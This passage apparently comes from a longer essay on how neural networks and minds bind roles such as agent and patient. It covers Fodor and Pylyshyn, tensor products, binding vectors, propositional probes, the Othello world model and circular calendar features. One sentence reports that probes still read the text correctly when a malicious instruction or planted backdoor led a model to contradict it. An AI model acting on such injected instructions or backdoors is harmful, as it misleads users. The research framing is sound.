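In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used this problem to argue against connectionism, the attempt to explain thought with networks of simple connected units. They considered some connectionists' suggestion of building the role into the feature. The belief that John loves Mary becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, where the agent is the one who loves and the patient is the one who is loved. The belief that Mary loves John becomes {Mary-agent, loves, John-patient}, so the two beliefs now have different representations.

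The repair fails as soon as someone believes two such things at once. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would be

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

but the same set fits the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. It also fits the belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. Nothing in the set connects Mary with the loving rather than the hating.

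More specific features, such as one for being the agent who loves Mary, would separate these beliefs. But the system would then need roughly as many basic features as a language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even this system would represent "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" and "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary" identically, unless it had further basic features to distinguish them.

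Features with built-in roles also leave systematicity unexplained. "John-agent" and "John-patient" look related only because the researcher's labels share a word. In the network they are separate units, no more similar to each other than to a unit for having a handle. A network could therefore have one without the other, but anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that most animals are systematic too, so that an animal able to pick out a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to pick out one of a triangle larger than a square. They explain systematicity by proposing that the two thoughts about John and the girl are mental sentences made of the same parts.

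In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of the argument, someone could build a systematic network but could just as easily build an unsystematic one, so being a network doesn't explain why all minds are systematic. Some philosophers answer that evolution could explain systematicity, since animals survive by keeping track of objects whose properties keep changing. Training might likewise explain it in a language model whose text describes most people both as agents and as patients. This would make systematicity a product of the model's history instead of its design. The argument sets a higher standard, but it is not obvious that a good explanation has to meet it.

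The argument against lists of features is much stronger than the argument against networks. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed connectionists avoid structured representations, when many connectionists had been trying to build them.

### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky's tensor products are the best-known attempt. Each role gets a vector of its own, and binding a person to a role means multiplying every number in the person's vector by every number in the role's vector. The results form a table. Let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role be (0, 1). Then John as agent is

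$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} \otimes (1, 0) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The representation of each sentence is the sum of two such tables. (The verb could have a third role, but it would contribute the same to both sentences.)

$$\text{John loves Mary} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\2 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

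$$\text{Mary loves John} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The totals now differ, although the method still uses addition. Taking the dot product of each row with (1, 0) gives the vector for the agent. For the first sentence, the result is (1, 2), the vector for John.

Adding "Bill hates Sally" to the same table would again obscure who did what to whom, because the agent column would hold John plus Bill and the patient column Mary plus Sally. We can fix this by multiplying again to bind each clause's whole table to a role in the larger sentence. If causes and effects have separate roles, the two "because" sentences also get different representations. But the tables grow quickly with nesting. If a person's vector has 1,000 numbers and there are ten roles, a simple clause takes 10,000 numbers and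 a clause within a clause takes 100,000.

### Parts that are present and parts that can be recovered

In this example John's vector is simply the first column of the table, but that is an accident of the chosen role vectors. Let the agent role be (1, 1) and the patient role be (1, −1) instead. Then

$$\text{John loves Mary} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\2 & 2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2 & -2\\1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & -1\\3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

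No row or column of the result is (1, 2) or (2, 1). Dot products with (½, ½) still recover John, and those with (½, −½) recover Mary.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that being able to recover a part from a representation doesn't make that part a Classical constituent. On the definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. Writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John", but a network can be in the state above without the vector for John occurring anywhere in it. Classical explanations of systematic thinking rely on operations that respond to constituents, and Fodor and McLaughlin doubted that a network could have such operations without the constituents.

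Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositional representation. In a *concatenative* one, such as a written sentence, the parts are physically present in the whole. In the other kind, reliable procedures build the whole from the parts and recover the parts from it, whether or not the whole physically contains them. Van Gelder, David Chalmers and others argued that networks can perform structure-sensitive operations on representations of the second kind.

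The table above shows how this is possible. Reversing the signs in its second column gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\3 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is exactly the table for "Mary loves John" with these role vectors. The same operation exchanges agent and patient for any two people, and at no point does it compute the vector for either of them. So an operation can respond to constituents that are only recoverable. It doesn't follow that every network has such operations, and Fodor and McLaughlin could repeat that nothing about networks in general guarantees them.

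Murat Aydede thinks the two sides are closer than they seem. In his view, concatenation is only one way to physically realize constituents, and a network that is sensitive to recoverable constituents may well have a language of thought. This seems right for interpretability too. When researchers measure a feature's strength with a dot product, they recover the feature from an activation that is just a list of numbers. It is more useful to ask whether the network's later layers use the feature, and experiments can address that.

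### Binding vectors in a language model

A language model computes a separate activation for each word, so it never has to combine John and Mary into one sum, but it must still represent which words belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives.

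They proposed that the model adds a kind of tag to each activation:

| First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|
| Alice + $p_0$ | Bob + $p_1$ |
| France + $c_0$ | Thailand + $c_1$ |

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are *binding vectors* for people, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the corresponding vectors for countries. To answer a question about Alice, the model selects the country whose binding vector matches hers.

If this is right, exchanging the tags should exchange the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference $c_1 - c_0$ by averaging over many passages. They added it to the activation for France and subtracted it from the activation for Thailand, leaving everything else alone. They did the same with the people's tags, and then with both sets at once. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b, a model from 2023, still gave the answer that the passage supports:

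| Tags exchanged | Questions about first person | Questions about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also worked fairly well across tasks. On passages with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, tags estimated from the same kind of passage gave 88% accuracy, tags from a task about fruits gave 80%, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. The model was worse at distinguishing tags that lay close together. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so the tags are not its only means of binding.

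In the last row of the table, Alice and France carry the second tag instead of the first after both exchanges, yet the model answers as before. This suggests that only the match between tags matters. Linguists use numbers similarly when they analyse "Somebody loves everybody" as "[Somebody 1][[Everybody 2][1 loves 2]]", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on compositionality. Swapping the 1s and 2s throughout would not change the sentence's meaning.

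The model needs the binding vectors to represent where Alice lives, but they don't seem to refer to anything about Alice or France. A researcher who found such a direction in an SAE might label it "first pair mentioned". That label could predict very well when the direction is active and still not describe anything the passage says about Alice.

### Position, name or pointer

Later work found that models combine several ways of retrieving a bound item. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared three of them using lists such as these:

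- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Alternative: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They ran the model on the alternative prompt, copied the activation at its last position into the same position of the original prompt, and let the model answer. The copied activation contains whatever the model uses to look up the answer, and each mechanism predicts a different result:

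| Mechanism | What the copied activation carries | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "the pair with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" itself | pie |

If the copied activation had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated near the beginning and end, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of the answers of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model. Many of the remaining errors landed on neighbouring groups, as if the model could locate the right group only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for much of this weakness. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and a formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

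The reflexive mechanism makes sense because a language model processes text from left to right. When it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet reached "tea", so it can't store "tea" there to use later when answering "Who loves tea?". Copying the pointer might look the same as copying an answer the model had already chosen, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a separate experiment to rule out the second explanation.

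The same model can therefore represent that Ann loves ale through Ann's place in a list, through her name or through a pointer to the drink. Her place in the list is not part of the fact that she loves ale. The components differ, but the fact represented is the same, as with the two notations for sixty.

These experiments test whether the model pairs the right items more directly than they test whether it represents each item's role. In "Alice lives in France", only Alice can be the resident, and of Joe and jam, only Joe can love the other. Once the model has paired the items, their kinds determine their roles. "John loves Mary" is harder because both are people. A better test would use a passage such as "John loves Mary. Mary loves Bill." and ask "Who loves Mary?" and "Who does Mary love?". Tagging each name only by sentence would link Mary to both men without showing which of them loves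 her. A researcher could then try to swap the roles within one sentence without changing the pairings.

There may also be no single activation that contains the whole situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B passages about objects in up to seven boxes and trained classifiers to read the boxes' contents from the model's activations. The activation at the final position did not consistently encode the contents of every box. The model may store the information about each box at the positions where the passage mentions that box, and retrieve only what a question requires.

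### Colours and shapes in images

Models that process images face the same problem. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. Declan Campbell and colleagues argued in 2024 that failures of binding explain why vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could describe complicated photographs but made mistakes when counting or locating a few simple objects. The models did worse when objects in a scene shared features, as one would expect if the models were attributing one object's features to another.

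In 2025, Darina Koishigarina and colleagues studied CLIP, an older model that gives images and captions vectors in a shared space. CLIP often matches a picture to a caption that swaps the objects' colours. Yet a simple classifier could tell from the image vector alone which colour went with which shape, and another could do the same from the caption vector. CLIP's comparison of the two vectors made poor use of this recoverable information. Van Gelder's distinction is therefore incomplete, because a part that a researcher can recover may still play no role in what the system does.

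Also in 2025, Rim Assouel and colleagues reported that several newer vision-language models bind features using an index for each object's location, regardless of what the object looks like. They traced binding errors to failures of this indexing. Such an index resembles the binding vectors for Alice and Bob, although location is at least a property of the object in the picture.

### From features to propositions

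An SAE splits each activation into features but doesn't bind them. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas pointed this out in 2024, in a survey of ways networks might combine features into relations. They warned that a network's method of binding could mislead researchers searching for features, because one feature might appear in several versions.

With the first pair of role vectors, the tensor product for John as agent, written out row by row, is (1, 0, 2, 0), and the one for John as patient is (0, 1, 0, 2). These two directions are at right angles, so comparing them would not reveal that both concern John. An SAE might well learn a unit for each. Its dictionary would then contain the "John-agent" and "John-patient" that Fodor and Pylyshyn complained about, and the network would look unsystematic even though it had built both from the same vector.

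If the model instead binds by addition, an SAE might find one unit for Alice and another for her tag, and the list of active units at her name would be accurate. But to learn where she lives, a researcher would still have to compare her tag with the tags at other positions, and an SAE processes only one position at a time.

*Propositional probes* add this missing step. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already tested whether classifiers could read statements from activations, such as that a beaker holds a certain amount of coloured liquid after a series of instructions. Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt went further in 2024 with a method that, given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", first identifies the names and occupations at individual words. It then compares their activations within a *binding subspace*, a set of directions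 in which Greg's activation resembles that of "nurse" but not that of "physicist". It outputs a formula such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

The probes, trained on simple templates, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, and in some cases were more accurate than the model's answers. When a malicious instruction, a planted backdoor or a gender stereotype led the model to contradict the text, the formulas decoded by the probes still tended to match the text. This suggests that the model had represented the situation correctly and made its error afterwards.

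The researchers supplied part of the structure by fixing the possible predicates in advance. An occupation can fill only one of them, so the probe doesn't have to identify the relation as *works as*. It also doesn't have to identify who is on which side of the relation. Decoding Loves(John, Mary) rather than Loves(Mary, John) would require a further step, because an unordered match between two names doesn't show who loves whom.

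In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that researchers should interpret a system in terms of propositions and its attitudes to them, such as believing something or wanting it to be true. His central challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers. An entry might be "believes that John loves Mary".

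Existing methods provide only some of what such an entry needs. SAEs find concepts more readily than whole propositions. Probes can find propositions, but usually only the ones that researchers thought to look for. A model's written reasoning contains propositions of every kind, but may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Attitudes are also hard to identify, because "John loves Mary", "Does John love Mary?" and "It's a lie that John loves Mary" could all produce the same bound representation, while a correct log would record a belief for only the first. The log also requires an account of what makes an internal state a belief, which is a philosophical question that better probes won't answer.

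### Whether the fact has an agent and a patient

"John loves Mary" is the best example so far of a representation whose referent seems to have structure. "60" and "LX" are written differently but name the same number, whereas "John loves Mary" may be true while "Mary loves John" is false. If so, something in the world makes the difference, and it is natural to suppose that this thing consists of John, Mary and love, arranged like the words. This fits Russell's claim that a fact and its symbol share a structure.

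However, if Mary doesn't love John, there is no fact for "Mary loves John" to mirror. People still understand the sentence, so its meaning can't be a fact. Russell recognized this difficulty and tried to do without false propositions. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he treated Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio as a relation between Othello and three separate things: Desdemona, loving and Cassio. The belief is true if there is also a fact in which loving joins Desdemona to Cassio.

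This account has to explain why Othello doesn't believe that Cassio loves Desdemona, since that belief would involve the same three things. Russell said that believing puts its objects in an order. Like a list of active features, the list {Desdemona, loving, Cassio} doesn't show who loves whom. The binding problem therefore remains even if the content has parts that match the words. Those parts would also need an arrangement, and a believer would still need some way to represent that arrangement.

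Possible worlds distinguish the two sentences without giving either one's content an agent or a patient. Ignoring everything except these two people's feelings for each other, there are four possibilities:

| World | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

The content of "John loves Mary" is then the set {1, 2}, and the content of "Mary loves John" is {1, 3}. The rule that produces them is

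$$m(a \text{ loves } b) = \text{the set of worlds in which } m(a) \text{ loves } m(b)$$

The order of $a$ and $b$ matters to the rule, so a system that applies it must represent the roles. But the result is a set of worlds, none of which is an agent or a patient, so this is another case of functional determination. The order makes no difference when the relation is symmetrical, since "John is married to Mary" and "Mary is married to John" are true in the same worlds.

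A follower of Russell can object that this only moves the structure into the worlds. Worlds 2 and 3 must differ somehow, perhaps because one contains a fact made of John, loving and Mary in that order. That may be so, but it is a claim about what worlds are like, and the need to represent who loves whom doesn't establish it.

There is also reason to doubt that facts have the same order as the words that describe them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparing maps with sentences, notes that any map that shows Boston north of New York also shows New York south of Boston. The same arrangement of the two cities makes both "Boston is north of New York" and "New York is south of Boston" true. A fact that matched the first sentence part for part would contain *north of* with Boston first, while a fact that matched the second would contain *south of* with New York first. One could say that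 there are two facts, but that seems extravagant. If there is instead a single fact containing a relation with no built-in direction, it no longer mirrors either sentence.

### Beliefs that are true in the same worlds

Defenders of structured propositions can use the same example against the view that contents are sets of possible worlds. The two sentences about Boston are true in exactly the same worlds, so on that view anyone who believes one believes the other. But a child who has learned "north" and not yet "south" might believe only the sentence that uses "north". Beliefs about arithmetic raised the same problem. Structured propositions avoid it here because one proposition contains *north of* and the other contains *south of*.

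Sets of worlds are therefore too coarse for some purposes, but finer distinctions don't have to come from parts of the proposition. Fodor's theory suggests that they could come from mental sentences, since two of these can differ in structure even though the same worlds make them true. The child has one of the sentences about Boston in the belief box but not the other. Hartry Field accepts mental sentences with meanings but doesn't postulate propositions at all.

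A defender can object that if content is supposed to explain inference and behaviour, and the child acts on one sentence but not the other, then the two sentences differ in content and not just in form. This is a fair point, and the strongest reason to want contents finer than sets of worlds, but it supports a conclusion about content, not about the referent. The child who learns "south" gains a second way to represent the same position of the two cities.

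## Game boards and days of the week

A child with a map doesn't need the words "north" and "south" to represent where Boston and New York are. One dot stands for Boston and another for New York, and the first is above the second because Boston is north of New York. Parts of the map stand for parts of the world, and relations between parts of the map stand for relations between parts of the world. If $r(x)$ is the place that dot $x$ stands for, then

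$$a \text{ is above } b \text{ on the map} \iff r(a) \text{ is north of } r(b)$$

A photograph of a face works in much the same way, with one patch for the nose and another below it for the mouth. In these cases, the referent has parts that match those of the representation. A map can also have features that match nothing in the country it shows, such as a fold in the paper.

Matches of this kind are easy to find. Seven mugs in a row on a shelf match the days from Monday to Sunday, but they don't represent the week. They would represent it if someone used one mug each day, from left to right, and looked at the shelf to find out what day it was. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea counts a structural match as representation only if the system uses it. The system's processing has to respond to the relation between the internal items, and the match with a relation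 in the world has to help explain why the system succeeds. One of his examples is the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and rats seem to use these links to plan routes. The cells' positions in the brain don't matter, because neighboring cells often stand for places far apart.

### Finding the parts of a perception

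*Mental structures* (Lande, 2020) explains that because psychologists can't inspect a perception as they would a map, they work out its parts from which mental states can, cannot or must occur together. In one experiment, people judged whether an outline was a perfect circle when it was placed between a smaller outline and a larger one. The task became much harder when the bumps and dents of the surrounding outlines lined up with those of the target, and was no harder than usual when they didn't. Interfering with the perception of the curves interfered with the perception of the whole shape, as one would expect if representations of the curves are parts of the representation of the shape.

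A psychology experiment also suggests that people represent a curve's width and height separately. Staring at curves that varied in width but not in height changed how wide a new curve looked to people, but not how tall it looked.

Lande points out that geometry can't explain these results. Every bumpy outline has curves, whatever happens in the viewer's mind, so the experiments had to show that people represent the curves separately. The match with the world is also only partial, since a bump is part of an outline but its width isn't part of the bump. In the earlier *Parts of Perception* (2018), Lande argued that perception is compositional and that its structure also reflects spatial patterns in the perceiver's surroundings. He took this to be a basic difference between perception and thought.

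A set of representations can also match the structure of the world when none of them has parts. Lande imagines a device that measures the distance to a surface and sounds a louder tone for closer surfaces. The order of the tones by loudness matches the order of the distances, but a loud tone doesn't contain the quieter ones. So evidence that a network's representations have a matching order isn't evidence that any of them has matching parts. Researchers have found matching parts in a network trained on the board game Othello, and a matching order in how language models represent days and months.

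### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4, and the model had to predict the next one. The training data didn't include the rules or state which squares are next to each other, such as A4 and A5.

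After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorizing games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7% wrong, but on an untrained model they did little better than linear ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not along simple directions.

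Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model does represent the board with linear directions, but that earlier probes had used the wrong labels. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Suppose it adds a direction $d$ for "mine" and $-d$ for "yours". A black disc then contributes $d$ when black is about to move and $-d$ when white is, which averages to zero over a game, so no linear probe for "black" could work at every turn. Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with the new labels, compared with at most 75.0% with the old ones.

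An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose a listener has been calling out legal moves in your game, and beside them you find a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the game's exact state. You could test whether the listener relies on the seeds by swapping one and seeing whether the calls change.

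Li and colleagues did the equivalent. They altered the activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is particularly good evidence, since the model can't have learned from examples which moves are legal on such boards. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a direction to the activations. Turning a disc from "yours" to "mine" left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

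The model therefore has a separate representation for each square, which it uses to predict moves. It is less clear whether it has anything like a map of the board. Li and colleagues plotted the probe's directions and found that those for neighbouring squares formed a rough grid, but a jumbled version of the grid also appeared for an untrained model. Their interventions changed what was on the squares but not how the squares were related. A model that stored the board as a plain list, such as "A4 mine, A5 yours", would pass the same test if other parts of it had learned which squares lie in a line.

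### Whether the model has one coherent board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough to predict the moves. The model still used the board, though, because interventions late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors.

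In 2024, Lin and colleagues argued that the model works out the board from many separate rules, each covering a small region, instead of one general procedure. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, also in 2024, tested whether models represent the board coherently. A model that does should allow the same continuations after any sequence of moves that leads to the same board. The model trained on random games did well on this test, but one trained on championship games did badly, although most of its moves were legal. They also trained a model on taxi routes in New York. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its routes contained streets that don't exist, and it handled detours badly.

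Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with similar features and accuracies of up to 99%, and call this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work had provided. These results make it hard to doubt that such models represent the board, but they don't resolve Vafa's objection, because a model can represent the board accurately on most turns and still treat two sequences of moves that lead to the same position differently. The coherence of a model's representation seems to depend on the training data, and good performance on legal moves is not enough to establish it.

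### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction. They grouped SAE units with similar directions and examined the activations each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2, one group represented the days of the week in order around a circle. Others represented the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

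Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if it splits into two simpler features that either vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or never occur together, like different breeds of dog. A circle doesn't split in the first way. If day $d$ is at the point

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

then knowing the first coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the second, so the two are not independent. Rotating the axes doesn't help.

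Seven on-or-off features, one for each day, reproduce the seven points exactly if only one is active at a time and their directions point to the corners of a heptagon. But no direction in the plane gives the values that such a feature should have. A feature for Monday should be zero on the other six days. A direction can give those six days the same value only if their points lie on one straight line, and no line passes through more than two corners of a heptagon. A list of seven separate features also leaves out the order of the days, such as Tuesday coming between Monday and Wednesday.

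To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The table shows how many each model got right:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do calendar arithmetic, so a model can have a structure that matches the calendar without being able to calculate with it.

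In the two larger models, the researchers moved the starting day or month to a different point on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In Mistral, they also tried points all over the plane, and the answer depended on the angle. These models evidently use the position on the circle to determine the day.

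They could do that even if the order were irrelevant, just as a person can read a clock face with scrambled numbers after learning where each number is. Showing that a model uses the order requires evidence that it works out the answer by moving around the circle. Llama-3.1-8B, a related model, apparently doesn't. Feucht and colleagues found that it adds six and eight to get from August to February, and they also looked for the circles at each stage. The circle for the starting month is present at the word "August" throughout the network. At the end of the prompt, where the model works out the answer, it has combined the month and the number by layer 18, but no circle for the answer appears until layers 22 to 25. They didn't test other questions where the order might still matter, such as how many months separate July from September.

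### Between Monday and Tuesday

A circle also contains points between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Monday's activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts but disputed this interpretation. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it by similar amounts.

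They also gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far along a direction outside the plane of the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day outside that plane.

Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations between the days on the circle either. When a prompt said that a flight left sometimes on one day and sometimes on another, the activation usually stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, which match the order of the days but not the passage of time from one to the next.

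This makes it less likely that a point between April and May represents the end of April, though nobody has run the same tests on months. Gupta and colleagues warn that weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven, and that colours, which vary continuously, might behave differently.

### Where the circle comes from

The proof by Karkada and colleagues that word statistics place the months on a loop relies on a property of simple word embeddings, which capture the strongest patterns in a table of how strongly words are associated. A smaller invented example with four seasons shows how this works. The scores depend only on how far apart two seasons are in the year:

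| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A pattern, in this sense, is a list of numbers that the table only rescales when one multiplies the two together (mathematicians call it an eigenvector). This table has four:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), which the table multiplies by 9. It is the same for every season, so it doesn't affect their arrangement.
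- (1, 0, −1, 0), which the table multiplies by 3.
- (0, 1, 0, −1), which the table also multiplies by 3.
- (1, −1, 1, −1), which the table multiplies by 1.

The second and third patterns are the strongest ones that distinguish the seasons. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. With twelve months, the strongest patterns are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year, and the weaker ones are faster waves. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to more general notions of symmetry, and derives the circle of months and music theory's circle of fifths as cases.

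The word statistics that produce the circle of months reflect the calendar. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, and the circle remained. Their explanation is that the time of year affects how often each month appears with many other words. People write about snow in some months and harvests in others, so each month's associations resemble those of its neighbours. Tracing the circle to word statistics therefore doesn't show that it is unrelated to the calendar.

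The derivation does weaken two other inferences. If word statistics are enough to produce a circle, finding one is little evidence that the model needs it to reason about dates, as the GPT-2 results already suggested. A circle also doesn't prove that a cycle exists in the world, because a large body of fantasy novels with an invented calendar could produce a circle of months that never existed.

Parts of the geometry may also correspond to nothing in the world. The fourth pattern in the example puts spring and autumn on one side and summer and winter on the other. This pattern follows from scores that contain no information about weather, even though it could be read as separating mild seasons from extreme ones. For historical years, which lie along an open curve, the faster waves appear as ripples. A smooth decline in association as years get further apart is enough to produce these ripples,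 so they don't require a similar pattern in history.

Even where a model's geometry matches the calendar, the model can represent dates in other ways. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but does calendar arithmetic with remainders, which don't correspond to any parts of the year. The month and the number of months to add still determine the answer, and the model answers 82% of month questions correctly for intervals of up to a year. Compositional content therefore doesn't require a structural match. A model may represent something by matching its structure, as a map does, but showing this requires evidence that the model uses the match.
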